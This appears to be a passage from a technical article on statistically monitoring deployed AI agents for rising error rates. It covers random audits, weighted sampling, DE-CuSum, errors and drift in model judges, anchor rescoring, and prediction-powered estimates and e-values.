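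### Complaints are a biased sample

Many teams check only the tasks that customers complain about or that the agent hands to a person. Suppose 100 of a day's 1,000 tasks fail, and customers complain about 30 of the failures and 10 of the successes. A team that checks only the tasks with complaints will find that 75% of them failed.

A biased number can still serve as a baseline if the bias is constant, but complaints depend on customers as well as on the agent. If errors double and customers become half as likely to report them, the number of valid complaints stays at 30. If a new feedback button makes customers twice as likely to report errors, valid complaints double even though the agent has not changed. Complaints also miss some failures, since few people complain about a refund they were not entitled to. Handoffs can mislead too, because an update that makes the agent overconfident can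 cause more failures and fewer handoffs.

A random audit avoids selection bias by choosing tasks at random, regardless of how they went. The guarantee in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) relies on such an audit. The system checks a random sample from a recent window of tasks and calculates an upper confidence limit for the window's error rate. If the limit is above a set maximum, the system stops answering and hands cases to people.

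This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the system keeps running only if there is enough evidence that it is safe. A few labels often don't provide that evidence. For example, two errors in 20 checked tasks are normal for an agent with a 10% error rate, but the ordinary 95% upper limit on the error rate is 28%, and a limit that remains valid under repeated checking is higher.

An audit also stays random only if reviewers label every selected task. If they skip the longest transcripts, and long tasks fail more often, the audit will underestimate the failure rate.

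### Weights and the variance they add

A team can check every complaint and still get an unbiased estimate of the number of errors by using inverse-probability weighting, which divides each result by the probability that the task was checked. Suppose the team checks all 40 complaints and a random 2% of the other 960 tasks, about 59 tasks in all. An error among the complaints counts once, and an error among the others counts 50 times because only one in 50 of those tasks is checked. On average, the team finds 30 errors among the complaints and 1.4 among the others, which gives an estimate of 30 + 1.4 × 50 = 100 errors, the correct number.

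The large weights make the estimate noisy. One more or one fewer error in the 2% sample moves the day's estimated error rate by five percentage points. The standard deviation of the daily estimate is about 5.9 points, compared with 4.0 if the team had picked its 59 checks at random from all tasks. Reading every complaint therefore reduces precision about as much as discarding half of the checks would. It may still be worthwhile for helping customers or finding bugs, but it is a poor way to measure the error rate when most errors cause no complaint.

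The same thing happens in an e-detector. A bet with these weights keeps its guarantee, but the smallest checking probability limits how large the bet can be. If the bet is set so that an error found in the 2% sample doubles the gambler's wealth, an error found through a complaint raises it by only 2%.

Unequal sampling helps when a good predictor of errors is available. Suppose a risk score picks out 200 tasks that contain 80 of the 100 errors. If the team checks 15% of these and 3.7% of the rest, it again checks 59 tasks in total, but the standard deviation falls to 3.1 points. Plain random sampling would need about 60% more labels to match that. If an update then changes which tasks fail, so that 80 of the 100 errors are in the low-risk group, the estimate is still correct on average, but its standard deviation rises to 4.7 points, which is worse than with plain random sampling.

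Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, reaches a similar conclusion for a method that divides cases into groups and samples the likelier errors more heavily within each. Under mild conditions, the combined method beats either technique alone, even with a noisy predictor, though a very bad predictor can limit the gain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a small random sample to correct a much larger set of labels made by a model.

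### Taking more labels as the evidence rises

A random audit spends as much on a quiet week as on a suspicious one. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, describe a version of CUSUM that saves its labels for suspicious periods. They call it DE-CuSum, and it works as follows:

1. While the sum is at zero or above, check every task and update the sum as in ordinary CUSUM.
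2. When the sum falls below zero, stop checking. Add a small fixed amount for each skipped task until the sum is back at zero, then resume.
3. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches the threshold.

If an error scores +6 and a success scores −1, a success when the sum is zero lowers it to −1 and starts a pause. If the detector adds a fixed 1/30 to the sum for each skipped task, the pause lasts 30 tasks. A healthy agent's checking spells last 3.3 tasks on average, so the detector checks 10% of tasks. After the error rate rises to 20%, each spell has about an 11% chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 51, so the detector pauses about eight times on average before the alarm.

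The table compares this rule with an ordinary CUSUM on randomly chosen tasks, assuming that labels arrive immediately. Both use labels for the same share of a healthy agent's tasks and have the same ARL.

| Share of tasks read before the change | Delay with DE-CuSum | Delay with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 113 tasks | 113 tasks |
| 10% | about 375 | 1,130 |
| 2% | about 1,530 | 5,650 |

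At 1,000 tasks a day and a 2% sampling budget, DE-CuSum takes a day and a half to detect the change, while sampling tasks at random takes more than five and a half days. DE-CuSum is faster because it samples a larger share of tasks after the change, when the budget no longer applies.

Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that the ratio of DE-CuSum's worst-case delay to the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches 1 as the ARL grows, for any fixed limit on the share of observations taken before the change. This holds under both Lorden's and Pollak's definitions of worst-case delay, although under Lorden's the pauses must have a maximum length. The ratio approaches 1 because the pauses add a delay that does not grow with the threshold, and false alarms are no more frequent than with ordinary CUSUM.

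That fixed delay is large at small budgets. With a 2% budget it is around 1,400 tasks, far more than the 113 tasks of evidence, so the theorem is a poor guide to performance at ordinary ARLs. Larger budgets add less delay. In simulations with normally distributed data, using half the observations added little delay, and using a quarter added about six observations. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) extends the method to cases where the distribution after the change is unknown, by designing it for the least favorable case.

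Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a lower limit on detection delay for rules that use only past labels to choose which tasks to label. If such a rule can label a share *b* of a healthy agent's tasks, its worst-case delay exceeds the usual minimum by at least about 1/*b* tasks, because the change may come just after a label. With a 2% budget, that is only about 50 extra tasks. Nobody yet knows whether any rule can reach this limit.

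The proof requires a limit on the chance of an early false alarm. A long ARL is not enough, because a rule could choose at random at launch either to label everything or to raise an alarm immediately. With suitable odds and a suitable threshold, this rule would meet both the ARL requirement and the average label budget.

DE-CuSum suits checks that are expensive but quick, because it needs each result before it can choose the next task to check. If every label took seven days, 113 checks in a row would take more than two years. A team that stores transcripts can avoid this delay because, unlike a sensor reading that nobody took, a skipped task can still be checked later. As soon as one result looks bad, the team can send a whole batch of recent skipped tasks for checking.

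### Letting cheap signals trigger the checks

Cao also studies rules that monitor the inputs, which are available without labeling, and request labels only when the inputs look unusual. The alarm still depends only on labels. In tests on US census data, Cao applied models trained on California data to data from other states. When the models also made more errors in the new state, the input-triggered rule detected the change quickly, even with a label budget of 0.2%. The best of three rules based on label history took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long, with the largest gaps at the smallest budgets.

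The rule can request far too many labels when the inputs change harmlessly. Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California by similar amounts, but the income model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The rule still requested more than 99% of labels in DC. For an agent with a normal budget of 20 checks a day, a harmless change in the requests it receives could raise the number of checks to nearly 1,000. The rule also performs badly when errors rise but the inputs stay the same. In one such test with a 0.2% budget, it missed the change in all 500 runs. Adding a channel based on label history reduced the misses to 49. A team that uses this approach needs both that channel and a daily cap on checks.

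Users' behavior is more closely related to errors than the inputs are. People may retry a request, undo the agent's edit or take over the task themselves. Suppose users retry after 40% of failures and 5% of successes. When the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the retry rate rises from 8.5% to 12%. Whether a user retried provides only about a sixth as much evidence as a checked label, but it is known for every task within minutes. The simple formula gives a delay of about 1,300 tasks, or 31 hours, compared with 17 days for the late 2% sample.

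Unfortunately, the link between retries and errors can change too:

| What happens | Error rate | Retry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10% | 8.5% |
| Errors double | 20% | 12% |
| A more prominent retry button raises retries after successes to 9% | 10% | 12.1% |
| Errors double, but wrong answers become more convincing and only 20% lead to a retry | 20% | 8% |

The effect of the new button looks the same as a doubling of errors, and the convincing wrong answers look like a slight improvement. Other signals have similar problems. Users who stop reading an agent's edits will undo fewer of them, and staff may take over fewer tasks during a holiday because fewer of them are available.

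Disease surveillance gives reason for caution about these signals. *Evaluation of Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking* notes that data on emergency visits and internet searches arrive sooner than confirmed case counts but cannot separate COVID-19 from influenza. When Mellor and colleagues added symptom reports from England's online health service to their norovirus forecast, the forecast's average error rose from 7.2 to 15.4 cases a day.

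A retry chart is therefore more useful for triggering checks than for proving that the agent has become worse. When it raises an alarm, the team can send a random sample of 200 recent tasks for urgent review. An agent whose error rate had not changed would have about 20 errors in that sample, give or take four, and one whose error rate had doubled would have about 40. The review uses ten days' worth of the normal labeling budget. If the sample includes tasks with and without retries, the review also shows whether the 40% and 5% figures still hold. Small random audits have to continue even when the retry chart raises no alarm, because they are the only way to catch errors that users no longer notice.

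## How errors in a model judge distort the alarm

Many teams avoid waiting for checked labels by having a second model read each transcript and mark it pass or fail. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe scoring the outputs, often with such a judge, as the most common way to monitor language-model applications for drift. Judge labels are cheap and arrive almost immediately. But a chart built on them tracks the judge's verdicts, which can shift without any change in the agent and can also fail to reflect a real one.

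### The apparent error rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of real successes that it passes. The share of all tasks that it flags is the apparent error rate:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rogan and Gladen published the correction based on this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges.

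Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. In 1,000 tasks with 100 errors, it flags 80 of the errors and 90 of the 900 successes, so the apparent error rate is 17% and more than half of the flags are wrong. If the true error rate doubles to 20%, the judge flags 160 errors and 80 successes, and the apparent error rate rises to 24%.

The judge's errors have shrunk a rise of ten points to seven. The factor of 0.7 is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, called Youden's J. The smaller rise and the noise from false flags together cut the KL divergence from 0.044 to 0.016 per task, so for an ARL of 10,000, the simple formula gives a delay of about 583 tasks instead of 207. A more accurate judge adds less delay. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether two review comments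 made the same criticism. With those figures, the delay would be about 317 tasks.

The team also has to estimate the baseline from judge labels. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 10% to 20% would drift upward at the 17% rate in this judge's labels and raise a false alarm after about 460 tasks, even though the agent was healthy.

### A false alarm and a hidden failure

Constant judge errors only slow detection. Changes in those errors are more serious because they can set off an alarm when the agent has not changed. Suppose the agent's error rate stays at 10%, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The judge then flags 180 of every 900 successes, and the apparent error rate rises from 17% to 26%. A real doubling of the agent's errors would raise the apparent rate only to 24%, so a chart tuned to detect a doubling would raise a false alarm after about 380 tasks, sooner than it would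 for the doubling itself. A fall in specificity to 0.82 raises the apparent rate about as much as a doubling does. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most tasks are successes. At a 10% error rate, losing one point of specificity raises the apparent rate by 0.9 points, while losing one point of sensitivity lowers it by only 0.1.

It is worse when a change in the judge hides a real rise in errors. Suppose the real error rate doubles to 20% while the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.45. In 1,000 runs, the judge flags 90 of the 200 errors and 80 of the 800 successes, so the apparent error rate stays at 17%. If the judge becomes more lenient overall, and so flags fewer successes too, a smaller drop in sensitivity can hide the same rise. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.94, the apparent rate is still about 17%.

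Improving the judge can also hide a failure. If the judge's sensitivity rises to 0.9 and its specificity to 0.95 while the agent's error rate rises from 10% to 14%, the apparent error rate is 16.9%.

Even a better detector cannot separate a change in the agent from a change in the judge using judge labels alone, because the stream of labels looks the same in each pair of cases. An e-detector keeps its ARL guarantee, but the guarantee is about flags, so an alarm is evidence that flags have become more common, not necessarily that errors have. Statistical correction with checked labels has a similar limit if the team measured the judge only once. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption that, for a given true result, the judge behaves the same way on the calibration data as on the data it is scoring.

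### Why the agent and the judge can change together

A hidden failure needs two changes at once, but one event often causes both. If the agent and the judge use the same provider's alias, a single update replaces both models. Separate models can also make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and found that the judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. That study compared judges with one another, but it gives some reason to expect that an agent's mistakes will also look right to a judge of similar ability.

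A fault can also produce a kind of error that the judge's instructions don't cover. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied test conversations with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Several faults that the developers had already fixed came back in a later batch, and the gate missed those too.

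The judge behind this gate detected many of the problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described faults in the shopping cart or in confirming the order. But its scoring sheet had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The gate used none of the three scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Its sensitivity to these defects was therefore close to zero, and a chart of its verdicts would have stayed flat however common the defects became. A team can find a fault like this before launch by running transcripts with known errors through the whole pipeline.

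Longer answers are a less certain cause of distortion. Early model judges often preferred the longer of two answers, so an update that made an agent wordier could have made it look better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no such preference in 21 judges, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) instead added harmless padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of about 0.13 in the stronger judges and 0.55 in the weakest. Both studies had judges compare two answers, so neither shows how length affects a pass or fail verdict on a single task.

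The judge's accuracy can also change because the cases change, even if the judge and the agent stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that agrees less with people for this reason. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that one judge's error rate was 2.3% on a film catalog, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon products. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of successes in short conversations and 30% in long ones, and the agent fails on 10% of both. If the share of long conversations grows from 20% to 50%, the apparent failure rate rises from 17% to about 24%, as it would if the agent's true failure rate had doubled.

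### How often judges and graders are wrong

Norman and colleagues' study of about 541,000 judgments, collected in March and April 2026, found that a judge's accuracy depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference label in 96% of comparisons on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, but in only 85% on MT-Bench, where the labels are expert preferences. Llama 3.3 70B scored 84% on MT-Bench but only 66% on JudgeBench. A judge's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular agent's transcripts.

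Model judges make more errors on harder cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, with many of the questions chosen because people disagree on the answer. The models differed from the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of the questions.

A model judge's consistency does not show that it is accurate. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent judgments on repeated runs, yet it strongly favored answers in one position. A constant bias like this is less damaging to change detection than it sounds, because it becomes part of the baseline.

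Automated tests make errors too, mostly by passing bad work. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of AI agents on the SWE-bench Verified software tasks. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The benchmark's automated tests had passed 265 of these changes, but the maintainers would have merged only about half of those 265, after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. Across the five models studied, the tests' pass rate was on average 24 percentage points above the adjusted merge rate. The tests rarely rejected acceptable work, doing so on one of the 27 issues that METR checked. They therefore had high specificity but low sensitivity as a detector of bad code.

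The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Some rejections of AI code were about style, which not every team would count as an error, and the agents could not respond to feedback as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current agents.

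METR also found hints that the gap had widened by about ten points a year as models improved, but the trend was weak and depended on which models METR included. If the trend is real, a fixed grader can still become less sensitive as the agents it grades change.

### How stable judges are over time

Few studies have tracked one hosted judge for long. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks and describe long-term stability as an open question. Most of the evidence comes instead from scoring the same items with successive versions of a judge.

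Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with 348 texts based on machine-learning papers. Many people expect newer judges to be stricter, but the changes went both ways:

| Update | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | stricter by 0.73 standard deviations |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones |
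| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score |

The new Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its verdicts might not have noticed the collapse. The same model could still distinguish good work from bad on code reviews, so passing a test in one domain does not show that a judge will work in another.

Newer judge models are not reliably more accurate either. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighboring models in two judge families, and only two showed a dependable gain in accuracy. Both gains came from replacing a very small model with a larger one.

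### Freezing the judge

The simplest solution is to keep the same judge. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can freeze the weights, the prompt and the code that reads the verdicts. Using a dated version from a provider offers weaker protection because, as Zhang and Yang point out, it does not guarantee frozen weights.

Freezing the judge prevents only changes to the judge itself. Its specificity can still fall when conversations get longer, and its sensitivity can still fall when the agent starts making unfamiliar errors. A frozen judge also becomes outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, study how well a judge trained on today's answers performs on those of future models, which is the situation of any team that upgrades its agent but keeps its judge.

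When the team eventually has to replace the judge, it can run both versions on the same stored transcripts and set a new baseline from the new judge's labels. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on cases of known quality, which shows whether the new judge has only become stricter or more lenient, ranks cases differently, or can no longer tell them apart. The check correctly identified the kind of change for GPT-5.5 but understated its size: 12.5% of verdicts crossed the cutoff on the test cases, compared with 33% in the larger pool.

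### Rescoring a fixed set of checked cases

A more thorough fix is to keep testing the judge during monitoring. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, sets aside a group of cases with human labels, called anchors, before monitoring begins. After every fifth live task, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. A second e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has moved from its starting value. The anchors never change, so a change in the agent cannot affect their scores. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or within a set number of tasks after it, the system attributes the change to the judge.

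Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after item 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four runs. The method never attributed the change to the agent in these runs, but this was partly guaranteed because the main chart could detect only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

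A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it makes a healthy agent look worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the agent in the other ten. On a second dataset, where the new prompt had a larger effect, it was right in all 120 runs. The method needs enough anchors to detect a judge change before the main alarm goes off. In an artificial test with too few anchors, it mistook 48 of 60 judge changes for agent failures.

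A fall in the judge's sensitivity is also much easier to detect when errors make up a large share of the anchors. If the agent fails 10% of the time, a random set of 200 anchors contains only about 20 errors, so a fall in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.45 reduces the number of flagged errors from about 16 to 9. If half the anchors are errors, the same fall reduces the number from 80 to 45.

Li acknowledges several gaps. The human labels go stale if the team's standards change, and because the method pools all topics, it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one. When the agent and the judge change together, the verdict is "judge", and the agent's fault is not identified until someone has repaired the judge. The design also misses new kinds of agent error that an unchanged judge cannot detect. The anchors contain only old errors, so their scores stay the same and neither chart gives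 an alarm.

### Charting agreement between judge and expert

Only fresh cases can reveal that problem. An expert can label a random sample of recent tasks, and a second chart can track how often the judge disagrees. For the judge in the example:

| What happens | True error rate | Apparent rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| Agent's errors double | 20% | 24% | 12% |
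| Specificity falls to 0.8 | 10% | 26% | 20% |
| Errors double, sensitivity falls to 0.45 | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| Errors double, judge becomes more lenient (0.6 and 0.94) | 20% | 17% | 13% |

Disagreement stays nearly the same when only the agent changes, and it rises sharply in the third and fourth rows. In the last row, the lenient judge misses more errors but wrongly flags fewer successes, so total disagreement barely changes. The team should therefore chart missed errors and wrong flags separately. Missed errors rise from 2% of tasks to 8%, and detecting that rise takes about 175 expert labels by the simple formula.

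Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. This judge agrees with the expert on 89% of tasks, while a useless judge that passed every task would agree on 90%. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is about 0.53 for this judge and zero for the useless one.

Detecting the fall in specificity takes about 270 expert labels, or nearly two weeks at 20 a day. The same labels can be used for an ordinary chart of true errors, which would detect a doubling after about 207 labels, whatever the judge did. The chart of true errors is therefore the better alarm for a hidden failure, and the disagreement chart helps explain the failure.

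Experts can also drift and be influenced. In the study of recommenders, the labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls people toward agreeing with it. Reviewers should record their own verdict before seeing the judge's.

### Using several judges

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to be wrong about the same tasks. The design effect for correlated tasks also applies to judges. Kohli's nine judges, drawn from seven model families, had errors with an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The best single judge matched or beat the majority vote, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using one judge repeatedly helps even less, since Yang and colleagues found correlations above 0.94 between repeated votes of the same Qwen model.

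Judges can make correlated errors even when each is the strongest model from a different provider. Hossain and colleagues' three judges from different providers were each right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the panel of three strong judges.

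A second judge is more useful as a check on the first. If one provider updates its model, only that judge's flag rate should change, whereas a fault in the agent should usually change both. This comparison needs no expert time and can run on every task. It fails when both judges miss the same new kind of error, and the measured correlations suggest this will happen often.

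## Combining a few checked labels with many judge labels

A team with 1,000 judge labels and 20 checked labels a day can use both. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe a method that takes most of its data from a model and uses the checked labels to remove the model's bias. To estimate an agent's error rate, the team does the following:

1. Calculate the share of all tasks that the judge flags.
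2. On the checked tasks, subtract the judge's flag rate from the true error rate. The difference is the correction.
3. Add the correction to the flag rate from step 1.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, as before. These are the average results:

| What happens | Flag rate on all tasks | Correction | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 17% | −7 points | 10% |
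| Errors double | 24% | −4 points | 20% |
| Specificity falls to 0.8 | 26% | −16 points | 10% |
| Errors double, sensitivity falls to 0.45 | 17% | +3 points | 20% |

The estimate is right on average in every row, including the last two, where judge labels alone would cause a false alarm or hide a failure. The average correction is the true error rate minus the flag rate, so adding it to the flag rate gives the true error rate, however bad the judge is.

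The checked tasks must be a random sample of current traffic. If the team kept using last month's correction of −7 points after the specificity fell to 0.8, it would estimate an error rate of 19% for a healthy agent. A correction based only on tasks that drew complaints would also be wrong, because it would reflect the judge's errors on unusual tasks. If checked labels take a week to arrive, the correction will also be a week late.

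### What each checked label is worth

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. This judge disagrees with the expert on 11% of tasks, and chance determines which of those tasks end up in the checked sample. The variance of the correction is 0.105 per checked label, while the variance of the true results is 0.09. With this judge, the basic method is therefore less precise than using the checked labels alone.

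Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, *w*:

estimate = error rate on checked tasks + *w* × (flag rate on all tasks − flag rate on checked tasks).

Setting the weight to 1 gives the basic method, while setting it to 0 leaves the judge's labels out of the estimate. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased because the two flag rates are equal on average. If the checked sample has unusually many flagged tasks, it probably also has unusually many errors, and the second term lowers the estimate to compensate.

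The best weight follows from the variance. Let *Y* be 1 for a real error and *F* be 1 for a flag. With unlimited judge labels, the variance per checked label is

Var(*Y*) − 2*w* Cov(*Y*, *F*) + *w*² Var(*F*).

This is smallest when *w* = Cov(*Y*, *F*)/Var(*F*), where it equals Var(*Y*) × (1 − ρ²). Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate these quantities from a judge's sensitivity and specificity. For the example:

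- Var(*Y*) = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- Var(*F*) = 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141
- Cov(*Y*, *F*) = 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.063.

The best weight is 0.063/0.141 ≈ 0.45, and ρ² is 0.063²/(0.09 × 0.141) ≈ 0.31. The variance falls by 31%, so each checked label is as informative as 1/0.69 ≈ 1.45 checked labels used without the judge, and 20 checks a day are as informative as 29. Having 1,000 judge labels a day instead of an unlimited number barely reduces this gain.

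The gain depends on both the judge and the error rate. With the same judge, a checked label is worth 1.75 at a 20% error rate and almost 2 at 50%. Lee and colleagues likewise found that their correction for judge errors had its greatest advantage near 50%. With a judge as accurate as GPT-5.4 was on peer-review comments, each checked label would be worth 2.6 at a 10% error rate.

Chen and colleagues note that for pass or fail results, 1 − ρ² is the theoretical limit for large samples, so getting much more from the judge labels requires a better judge, not a better formula. Before model judges existed, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They combined human ratings with the automatic text metrics of the time, saved only 7–13% of the cost, and proved that no unbiased estimator could do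 better.

The team also has to estimate the weight, which is hard with few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tuned weight beats checked labels alone only if the judge's correlation with the truth is high enough for the number of labels. For normally distributed data and *n* checked labels, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), or about 0.24 for 20 labels. The example judge's correlation of 0.56 is above this threshold, but the formula is only a rough guide when errors are rare. At a 10% error rate, 20 checked labels have a 12% chance of including no errors, in which case they provide no information about how well the judge detects errors. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and estimate the error rate introduces bias and makes confidence intervals too narrow. The team can avoid this by setting today's weight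 from earlier labels.

The method also reduces the number of checked labels a team needs to compare two versions of an agent in a staged release. If the versions have error rates of 10% and 20%, the team needs about 200 checked tasks per version without the judge and about 120 with it. Each version needs its own correction because the judge may be more lenient toward one of them.

### Adding judge labels to a running-risk monitor

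Guangyi Zhang and colleagues turned this estimate into an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their method, PPRM, adds judge labels to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the running risk, the average error rate since monitoring began. It works as follows:

1. Before launch, estimate the normal error rate from checked and judge labels, and calculate an upper confidence limit for it.
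2. At each step, have the judge score a batch of tasks, check a random few, and calculate the combined estimate for that batch.
3. Average the estimates from all steps so far and subtract a margin for noise to get a lower confidence limit for the running risk.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from before launch plus a tolerance.
5. Recalculate the judge's weight for the next step from recent steps (the last 60 in the experiments).

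Each weight depends only on earlier data, so the estimates stay unbiased. The original test's limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore still holds for independent data, no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

A drawback of using judge labels is that they allow more extreme estimates. Suppose the weight is 0.45, and the judge flags 3 of 15 unchecked tasks and wrongly flags the one checked task, which is a success. The estimated error rate for that step is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0 − 0.45 = −0.36. If the checked task were instead an error that the judge missed, the estimate would be 1.09. The noise margin has to allow for this wider range, so the judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to compensate. In an image-classification test with an inaccurate labeling model, PPRM could be slower than checked labels alone when it used a fixed weight, but was about as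 fast with adaptive weights.

### How much sooner the alarm comes

Guangyi Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several standard benchmarks. Each step had one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, chosen because another model had failed them. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised its alarm at around step 500, while monitoring with checked labels alone raised one at around step 530.

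They also compared five models as sources of the extra labels, from weakest to strongest:

| Model supplying the extra labels | Average alarm, fixed weight of 1 | Average alarm, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

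The gains were modest in the main test, where the 15 extra labels per step cut the detection delay after the change by 9%, from about 330 steps to 300. Even GPT-4.1 with adaptive weights cut it by only 24%, to 250 steps. Adaptive weights helped the weaker models most, and without them the weakest model gave almost no gain. Newer models should do better, since all five tested are well behind the current ones.

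Much of the remaining delay comes from monitoring the running risk. An alarm before step 280 would not have been justified, however good the judge, because the running risk was within the limit until then. When the alarm came at step 500, 40% of the steps averaged into the running risk were from before the change.

For the agent in the running example, the choice of detector matters more than the judge. When the agent's errors doubled after 10,000 good tasks, the running risk took another 2,500 tasks to pass the limit. If the team checks one task in 16, as in the experiment, a CUSUM with scores of +6 and −1 needs 113 checked labels, or about 1,800 tasks, to raise an alarm without judge labels. The CUSUM has a long ARL instead of a lifetime guarantee.

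The same delay appears in *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for glide, a Python library that includes PPRM. The tutorial simulates an assistant with 100 conversations a week labeled by a judge, and people also review 20 of them. The assistant's hallucination rate starts at 28% and begins to climb after week 15, and the alarm limit is 30%. The weekly rate passes the limit in week 18, and the running average passes it in week 25. The alarm comes in week 38, when the weekly rate is already about 55%, even though the settings allow a 30% chance of a false alarm.

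### Prediction-powered e-values

Judge labels can also strengthen detectors that avoid this long memory by starting afresh at each possible change-point. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) does this for the betting methods, in which each task multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(*x* − 0.10), where λ is the bet and *x* is the task's result.

When nobody has checked a task, the new method puts a prediction in place of *x*. When someone has, it uses the same factor and adds a correction:

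λ × (true result − prediction) / probability of a check.

If the team checks 2% of tasks at random, it multiplies each correction by 50, because each checked task represents itself and 49 unchecked ones. On average, the corrected factor equals the factor the true result would have given. So even if the judge changes, the gambler still can't expect to gain while the agent is healthy, and any detector built from e-processes keeps its guarantee.

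The gambler's wealth must never become negative, so the large corrections force them to bet very little. With 2% of tasks checked, Csillag and colleagues' condition limits the bet to about 0.02, compared with 1.11 in the usual chart for a rise to 20%. Even with a bet of 0.02, a gambler who uses the judge's verdict as the prediction loses 98% of their wealth each time a check reveals a wrong flag.

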